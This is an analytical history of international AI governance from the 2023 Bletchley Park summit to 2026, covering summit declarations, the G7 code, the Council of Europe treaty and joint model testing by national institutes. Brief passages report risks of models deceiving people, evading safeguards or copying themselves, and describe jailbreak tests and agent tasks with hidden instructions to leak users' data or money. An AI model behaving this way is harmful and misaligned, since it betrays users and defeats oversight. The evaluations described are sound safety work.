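Alongside the EU, the ten countries were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and three partners from Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Singapore and South Korea). All eleven parties were founding members of the Global Partnership, and Sunak named the partnership and the G7 as foundations for the new agreement. The companies were eight American firms (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), the French firm Mistral AI, and Google DeepMind,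 a London-based part of Google.

Under the agreement set out in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government accepts a role in ensuring that someone other than the developer evaluates the frontier models built in its country. Evaluators should look for dangers to national security, public safety and society before and after a company deploys a model. Governments plan to pay for their own testing expertise, work towards common methods, and share results with other countries where the model will be available, if they can do so securely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

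Since American companies built most of these models, the United States gained the largest role in checking them. Other governments might see the results, which had some value for countries that use American AI but build little of their own. Britain wanted a larger role and set up a new AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models itself.

Sunak called this a landmark agreement. Its one change was that governments accepted that developers should not be the only judges of their own models, but no government gained the power to demand a model or stop its release. Some participants wanted to go further. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that they discussed turning voluntary promises into law, requiring developers to prove a model is safe before release, and testing models during training. They left all of these ideas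 for later summits.

China was one of 18 parties to the declaration, out of 29, that were not listed in the testing agreement. The others included India, which had co-founded the Global Partnership, and close American partners such as Israel and Ukraine. Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands were also absent, although the EU could speak for them. So a country's absence from the list does not show that Britain distrusted it. The evidence of distrust is stronger for China, because Dowden had said in advance that some sessions might not be appropriate for it.

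### Conflicting accounts of the second day

In one of the earliest reports, the Reuters journalists Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote on 2 November that the second day's talks did not include China's representatives. AFP was slightly more cautious in another early report, carried by eNCA, which said only that Britain had not invited China to the "more sensitive discussions".

China's science ministry contradicted the first version a day later, saying Wu had been present on Thursday, the second day. *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (Reuters, 2023) reported the statement and described the event he attended as a top-level ministerial meeting. Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The ministry told reporters to ask the British for details, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

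Both accounts can be true if Wu attended Donelan's track, since China would then have been at the summit on the second day but had no part in Sunak's meetings. Wu's rank suggests that he did, as he was junior to the presidents, prime ministers and other senior figures around Sunak. The other agreement of 2 November, the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), also suggests this, because it lists China among the countries that supported a scientific report on frontier AI. Participants in one of the roundtables that Donelan chaired that day concluded that countries should nominate people to the report's advisory panel, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

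None of this shows which sessions Wu attended. The roundtable summaries name the chairs but not the participants, and the published lists of countries don't reliably show who attended. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the declaration until October 2024, while Chile backed the declaration without being on the guest list. Mexico appears only in the statement on the scientific report.

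China was therefore certainly outside the published testing agreement, and Wu very likely attended a ministers' session. There appears to be no public evidence that he joined either of Sunak's meetings, although the Reuters headline refers to a "leaders' meeting". Horsfall similarly concluded in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one public meeting on risks.

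It is harder to tell whether China turned down the testing agreement or was never offered it. Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry would not explain why China "did not agree to the proposal", which suggests that it had received an offer. But when a journalist asked Sunak why China had not been invited to discuss testing, he didn't dispute the premise. Sandle and colleagues reported that he defended inviting China to some parts of the summit as in keeping with a policy of engaging where possible and guarding against risks. His answer and Dowden's remark make it more likely that Britain never made an offer.

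Sunak did not specify the risks he meant. A plausible one is that sharing the results of national security tests would reveal weaknesses, because the tests look for ways a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Most governments would hesitate to reveal those weaknesses to a rival. That is a reasonable argument for a small group, though it applies more to detailed test results than to the general principles that the eleven parties published.

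### Why Britain was the host and not the UN

Dowden made his fullest case for the summit at the UN, in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), where he conceded that governments might not yet know which forums should deal with AI. He and other British ministers gave several reasons for starting with a meeting of their own, but never publicly argued that the UN was unfit for the task.

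One reason for holding the summit outside the UN was speed. Dowden told the General Assembly that regulation was falling behind the technology and that even a yearly meeting would be too infrequent. Cleverly made the same point at Bletchley, saying that governments had to match the pace of technological change. Britain did move quickly, with less than five months between Sunak's announcement and the declaration. But this doesn't prove that the UN would have been slow to do the same thing, because a short statement without legal force is the easiest kind of text to agree on, and the UN had set up its own advisory body on AI in the weeks before the summit.

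Dowden also wanted companies to take part. He said AI required "a new form of multilateralism" because technology companies often have "country-sized influence" over it. States make the UN's decisions, whereas at Bletchley the heads of AI companies discussed testing directly with national leaders. Britain had an advantage as host. Sunak had announced in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give British researchers early or priority access to their models, and in October he cited this access as the reason Britain was well placed to set up a testing institute. The need to involve companies is the most convincing of the stated reasons for meeting outside the UN, because the testing agreement depended on their consent.

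The organisers also wanted few guests. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, said only about 100 people would be invited because the venue was small and the focus was tight (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). About 150 eventually came, far fewer than attend a UN climate conference.

The summit focused narrowly on frontier AI, particularly its use in biological and cyber attacks and the danger of losing control of it. A UN meeting would probably have had a broader agenda. Even among Britain's chosen guests, many raised bias, disinformation and the lack of computing power in poor countries, and wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as future ones.

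Analysts saw national ambition behind these reasons. In June Sunak had said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which would be hard to achieve if the UN handled the subject in New York or Geneva. Chatham House argued that the same ambition explained the invitation to China. It thought Britain could not lead on AI governance without involving China in some way, and might act as a mediator. Several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, so China's presence would also make the summit more important. This is an inference about motives, but it fits what Sunak said and did.

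The two-day design suggests another motive, which ministers don't seem to have mentioned. Britain could not have kept China out of a General Assembly debate, and could not easily have brought it into the G7 or the Global Partnership, the forums Dowden said Britain was using to work with like-minded allies. As sole host, Britain could include China on Wednesday and leave it out of selected meetings on Thursday. Dowden's UN speech shows why Britain might want to do this, as he also said it was important to build testing capacity "in liberal, democratic countries".

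The UN attended the Bletchley summit as a guest. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, joined Sunak's first session, and two of its agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, were on the guest list. According to Sunak, Guterres supported the plan for a scientific report. The plan borrowed the idea of the UN's climate panel, as Canada and France had done in 2018. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, agreed to lead the work. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes a panel of experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

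### The countries without a seat

Keeping the summit small left out most countries. Going by the list in the declaration, 165 of the UN's 193 members had no delegation of their own. The EU represented 21 of those, leaving 144 unrepresented. Of Africa's 54 UN members, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda backed the declaration. None of the ten countries in the testing agreement was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although people there use the same models.

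Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society organisations also criticised the summit, widely calling it a "missed opportunity", partly because it dwelt on speculative future dangers. Alex Davies-Jones of the opposition Labour Party told PoliticsHome that the organisers had excluded most of her party's contacts in universities, civil society and the technology sector. Of the 40 industry bodies on the guest list, 20 were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

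The usual reply is that the countries at Bletchley were few but important. They included China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and the parties to the declaration together had well over half of the world's population and most of its economic output. Companies from some of these countries were building the most advanced models, and a meeting about those models could hardly succeed without those countries. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support AI work in Africa, and the participants in the testing agreement hoped to help developing countries build their own testing skills.

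This is a decent defence of the declaration, which asked nothing of absent countries and was open to others later. It works less well for the testing agreement, whose parties had only about a seventh of the world's people. Expertise can't fully explain who was included, though the parties could argue that testing requires it and that few governments had it in 2023. China had plenty, while several of the parties had barely begun to build any.

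### How far the summit was a meeting of like-minded states

China spoke at the opening, a Chinese researcher chaired a roundtable, and Beijing supported two of the three main agreements. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both absolute monarchies, also backed the declaration. "Organised among like-minded states" is therefore wrong as a description of the whole summit. According to the UK Government, many participants concluded that the risks required them to look "beyond traditional groupings" and work with countries that held different views.

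The term "like-minded" does fit the testing agreement, and Sunak used it when he announced a deal among "like-minded governments and AI companies". It fits only loosely, because several liberal democracies at the summit were not included. In the agreement, the parties wrote of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which probably describes more accurately how Britain chose the participants.

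The testing agreement was more practical than the declaration. China helped to state the dangers in the declaration, while the smaller group behind the testing agreement began to decide how to measure them and planned to develop shared standards in due course. Its members also hoped to "expand their cooperation with further countries", but unlike the Global Partnership, they published no conditions for joining or procedure for applying.

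## The later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed Bletchley Park, each with a different list of signatories. China attended the Seoul meeting in May 2024 but signed none of its texts, then signed the main statements in Paris and New Delhi. The United States signed in Seoul, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and kept the two-tier format from Bletchley. On the first day, South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders and a few AI companies. Ministers met in person in Seoul on the second day. The organisers again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

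Governments adopted three texts, all of which appear in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024):

- In the Seoul Declaration, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported the creation of AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the EU agreed to it.
- In the Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the declaration, the same eleven parties promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to build a network among their institutes.
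- In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU dealt with the dangers of frontier AI in more detail.

The eleven parties to the first two texts were the same eleven that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* found it unclear why China was not a party to the Seoul Declaration, but suggested that Beijing might be reluctant to accept rules it saw as centred on the West. A simpler explanation for China's absence from the declaration is that it was not invited to the session where leaders agreed the text.

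Brookings' suggestion fits the ministerial statement better because China attended the ministers' sessions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) names 19 governments as the main participants in those sessions. China is the only one that did not adopt the statement. British officials wrote in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that China had joined that day's discussions on safety and that they looked forward to more, but they did not explain why it had not signed.

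It is not obvious what China objected to. The leaders' declaration commits to "protect and promote democratic values", but the ministers left that phrase out. They did mention human rights, but China had accepted those in the G20's 2019 principles. The larger difference from Bletchley was that the ministers went into much more detail about safety.

The ministers described two kinds of capability that could make a model a severe risk. A model might give non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless someone reduced them, and wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also accepted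 a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models built in their own countries, and planned to share test data through their safety institutes.

None of this was binding, and the ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals. But they had set themselves a specific task and a date, which the governments at Bletchley had not done.

Sixteen AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for measuring severe risks, define the level it considered intolerable, and not release a model that exceeded it. One signatory was the Chinese developer Zhipu, which accepted the idea of thresholds although its government did not sign the ministers' text. Brookings thought Beijing had probably approved this as a "trial balloon" to see what would happen if leading Chinese firms signed such commitments.

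### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It dropped "safety" from the title and invited far more people than earlier summits had. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and describes the main themes as investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Macron used the occasion to announce more than €109 billion of planned investment in France.

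The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, has 60 signatories on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They are 58 states, including China, India and the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives a total of 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64.

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, which split the parties to the Bletchley testing agreement, who had worked together until then. The other nine, including Japan, Canada, Germany and the EU, signed alongside China. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey, which had backed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Paris list, though their absence attracted much less attention.

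The signatories set out six priorities, including reducing digital divides and avoiding concentrated markets. Nine of them founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. A footnote in the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the nine as France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, India, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, planned a network to study its effects on jobs, and reaffirmed their support for new UN work on AI.

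The Paris statement covered safety in one short paragraph. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and AI's risks to information. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, and they proposed no thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals by then. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

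### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government also complained that the text was thin. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

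In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to tell what exactly in the statement the British government disagreed with. Britain may not have objected to any particular sentence, since its complaint was about what the statement left out. The complaint was accurate, because the statement has almost nothing on security and the French text limits it to civilian uses of AI. But Britain had accepted equally little detail on global governance at Bletchley, where it wrote the agenda. It may also have preferred not to differ from the new US administration, though no minister gave that as a reason.

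The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that Washington gave no official explanation. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, Britain wanted a more demanding text and the United States a less demanding one.

Vice President JD Vance came close to giving the American reasons in his speech on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

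Vance made two arguments against safety rules. He thought heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and he cited European laws on online content and data protection as burdens American companies already faced. He also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety regulation, because such rules can protect them from smaller rivals. That does happen in some industries, and it is a reason to check who benefits from a given rule, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. Vance still wanted international rules, but ones that would encourage the creation of AI rather than strangle it.

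He then said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the United States would block such efforts. He warned other governments that partnering with these regimes "never pays off in the long-term" and meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. He named no country in this passage, but he gave cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples, and CSIS took him to mean China.

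Vance's warning was about buying technology and forming partnerships. He did not say that China should have been kept away from the summit, and China signed its final statement. But he left little room for the kind of engagement Sunak had defended in 2023. He left the hall before the next speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described his speech as a sign of a widening "three-way rift" over the technology.

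Some European officials were so discouraged that they told CSIS they might ask for no more summits and focus instead on the UN and the Global Partnership on AI.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 February 2026, the first summit in the series to take place in the Global South. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

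Reports give different numbers of signatories, mainly because more countries joined within days. When the declaration came out on 21 February, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 88 signatories: 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were evidently the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, since The Pioneer lists both. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then signed, and Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported the Indian government's new total of 91. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the official Indian magazine New India Samachar, still gave that figure in the second half of March.

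Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) confirmed that the United States and China endorsed the declaration. Britain did too, making it the first main text of the series since Bletchley that all three had accepted. Iran and Myanmar, both under American sanctions, also endorsed it.

The list of signatories could be so broad because the declaration requires very little. It is not binding, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capacity across borders. Its seven themes include wider access to AI, economic growth, science and training. On safety, Daily Sabah reported that the signatories described secure and reliable AI as the basis for public trust and for getting the most out of the technology. Few governments would disagree with that statement, and it does not specify which dangers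 to test for.

AI companies also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi. One was to provide evidence about how people use AI in practice, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such evidence could be useful to economists and regulators, but the commitment is much weaker than the promise in Seoul to withhold a model that exceeds a risk threshold.

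The American delegation spent much of its effort on exports. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The "stack" is every layer an AI service depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Krishnan mentioned chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. This was the commercial side of Vance's message in Paris, where he had warned governments against authoritarian suppliers and offered America as the "partner of choice". Washington may have been willing to sign in New Delhi because the agreement restricted nobody's technology and so did not hinder American exports.

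### Did the texts become vaguer because China joined?

As the meetings grew and China signed more of the texts, the passages on safety appear to have become less specific. The table sets out the evidence.

| Text | Parties at adoption | China | United States | Britain | Most specific content on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warns of catastrophic harm, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
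| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Supports safety institutes and cooperation among them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Describes severe risks and plans proposals for thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | Notes earlier commitments and promises work on transparency |
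| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Calls for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, with voluntary initiatives |

The evidence supports part of this pattern. The two largest groups produced the weakest passages on safety, and CSIS thought that inviting over 100 countries to Paris had made consensus much harder. China declined to sign the most detailed text.

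China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains a much clearer warning than the Paris statement, so its presence can't explain why the warning became less clear. The size of the group doesn't fully explain it either. In Seoul, the 28 parties to the ministerial statement described the dangers in more detail than the eleven like-minded parties to the leaders' declaration had the day before. The larger group included India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose participation evidently didn't prevent a specific text.

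Seoul is therefore the only case that gives much support to blaming China, and even there China's reason for refusing is unclear. It may have found the statement too specific, in which case a version it could accept would probably have been weaker. Or it may have objected to something else, such as its exclusion from the leaders' session or the central role of safety institutes, when China had none at the time. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the drafts or an explanation from Beijing.

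The hosts' priorities explain more of the change in agenda. French officials had told CSIS by May 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit, six months before Donald Trump won the American election and nine months before China signed the Paris statement, so neither event can have caused the change. France wanted to attract investment and present itself as Europe's leader in AI. India wanted to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries and, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), to act as a counterweight to the United States and China. The shift had begun in Seoul, where Yoon added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the extra topics diluted the series.

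Changes of government also mattered, especially in Washington. Brookings had warned in 2024 that the process was fragile and that the American election would be a turning point. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul texts, while its successor sent Vance to Paris to dismiss concerns about safety. The new administration can't be held responsible for everything in the Paris statement, which it refused to sign, but negotiators may have softened the wording in the hope of winning it over. It probably influenced the New Delhi text more, because India needed wording that a government opposed to "hand-wringing about safety" could accept. The United States may have been at least as great an obstacle to detail in that text as China.

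Britain's change from Sunak to a Labour government in July 2024 had a smaller effect. Labour kept the institute that Sunak had founded, but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" days after the Paris summit.

The declarations may also have become vaguer partly because the detailed work had moved elsewhere. The first full edition of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley came out a week before the Paris summit, and researchers discussed loss of control at the summit's side events. Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also kept them by then, according to CSIS. None presented its safety framework at the summit, where they preferred to show new products.

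## Groups that write rules and test models without China

Smaller groups, none of which includes China, continued the detailed work that the later summit declarations left out. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, the Council of Europe negotiated a treaty, and public institutes from nine countries and the EU began testing models together.

### The Hiroshima code and its reporting system

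Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 G7 presidency. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include looking for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, securing models against theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Companies follow the code voluntarily, and at first outsiders had no good way to tell which ones did.

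In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD produced a questionnaire, tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries, and launched it on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Each organisation describes how it manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, so readers mostly have to rely on each organisation's own account.

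Thirteen companies promised to complete the first questionnaire, according to ITEdgeNews. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counts 19 companies in the first set of responses, which the OECD published in April 2025. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names seven of the thirteen among those that had filed by September: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and NTT. The OECD's own list begins with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. None of the companies named in these accounts is Chinese.

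The Chinese government had no say in the code or the questions, but a Chinese company could apparently still file a report. The OECD opens the system to developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI without mentioning nationality. Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments shows that at least one Chinese developer is willing to make promises of this kind.

Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round for Brookings and found that writing the reports had value inside and outside the companies. Such benefits help sustain a voluntary scheme, but they don't show that anyone's systems became safer. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026. Reports received by 1 September will feed into its next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

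### The Council of Europe's treaty

Unlike the G7 code, the Council of Europe's AI convention can create legal duties, but it has not yet taken effect. The organisation, which has 46 member states, began studying the idea in 2019 and negotiated the text from 2022 without China. The EU and eleven non-member states joined the negotiations: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other bodies also contributed.

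The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each government to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When a system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have somewhere to complain. Governments must also assess risks and consider whether to ban any uses, but they don't have to ban any.

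The rules for other private companies are looser. A government can apply the treaty's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles directly, the EU through its existing AI Act, and Ukraine chose to take other measures.

The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. It therefore has little bearing on the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley Park, and much more on cases such as a welfare office using an algorithm to refuse claims. Governments must report within two years of joining on what they have done, and must set up independent oversight at home. The treaty creates no court, and governments settle disputes with one another by negotiation or other peaceful means.

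The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026:

- the EU;
- 15 members of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom;
- five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

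Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further step in November. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified.

Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so the treaty needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states. A waiting period of just over three months follows, so even if four governments ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

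A state outside Europe that helped negotiate the treaty can sign it, as Australia and Mexico still could. Any other state has to wait until the treaty is in force and then obtain an invitation. Under the procedure described by the Council of Europe (2025), the state's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting for the government, normally writes to request an invitation. Officials consult all the member states and any outside parties, and a committee examines the request. Every government that has already joined the treaty must then agree. An invitation lasts five years, and a state that accepts it contributes to the cost of monitoring.

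Outside states use this route to join the organisation's other treaties. Seychelles joined its cybercrime convention in September 2026, and Kazakhstan joined one on criminal investigations in November. China could also ask to join the AI convention, but any party could block it, much as any member can block a new entrant to the Global Partnership. The text would also be awkward for Beijing, because its preamble opposes AI used for unlawful surveillance and censorship, and Article 5 protects the separation of powers, which the Chinese Communist Party openly rejects.

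### The network of testing institutes

The third group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent. Public institutes that test advanced AI launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

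The network's members contribute test questions, language skills and computing power. They publish test results and advice on how to test, but the network does not write laws. They have published three joint exercises so far.

| Exercise | Models | Method | Main result | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba or Swahili | Led it with Britain and Singapore |
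| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Safeguards usually slightly weaker outside English | Some input on a separate cybersecurity test |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated software tools | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% | None |

In the second exercise, which Singapore's institute led, the prompts included "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and requests for help with crimes. A third model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its judgments. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safety in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including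 Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two other models. Some of Singapore's tasks were openly harmful, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one model passed between 33 and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14 and 35%.

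Those figures may overstate how dangerous the agents were. The tests also counted an agent as failing if it refused an innocent task or, in some cases, couldn't get the tools to work. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in technical failure. Each test ran only once, the translators introduced errors into some tools, and a few agents identified the test as a simulation.

The institutes said they cared more about methods than scores, and the evidence on methods is more useful. Testers often use one AI model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automatic grading could miss a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

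Members do not have equal control over this work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined every member's documented role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The published reports may omit some smaller roles, and Canada may have preferred to specialise.

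### How the American change of policy affected it

The United States stayed in the network under Trump but took a smaller part in its joint testing. It helped lead the pilot under Biden, contributed a little to the second exercise and was absent from the third. There appears to be no official explanation, though the timing fits the Trump administration's impatience with AI safety. In June 2025 the administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

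CAISI hosted the network in San Diego that December, when members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", which suited Washington. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

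The United States was absent from the network's last joint test but has since had influence over its advice. According to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The members' first guide to good practice, finished in 2026, built on a NIST document about testing with benchmarks.

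The guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities, and make results comparable. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul that year and plan further guidance, particularly on agents. The membership has not changed since 2024. Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise published by October 2026, so for more than a year the network has produced advice on testing but no new joint results.

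### China's counterpart

China had no designated institute to send to San Francisco in 2024. Elmgren and Guest asked about its absence that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Several Chinese organisations were already doing similar work. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory's research and safety evaluations, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's role in meetings between Chinese and Western experts.

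In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, both joined six other bodies in launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to Tsinghua University, the other six are Tsinghua itself, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research centres that advise the government on industry and technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association China's self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing organisations rather than a single laboratory.

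DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association as a way for China to claim a seat in the international network. China has not gained one so far. The network's member lists do not include the association, none of the three joint tests credits it, and there appears to be no public record of formal contact between it and the network. Individuals do meet, however. The association held an official event at the Paris summit, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as a chance for foreign specialists to talk to its members.

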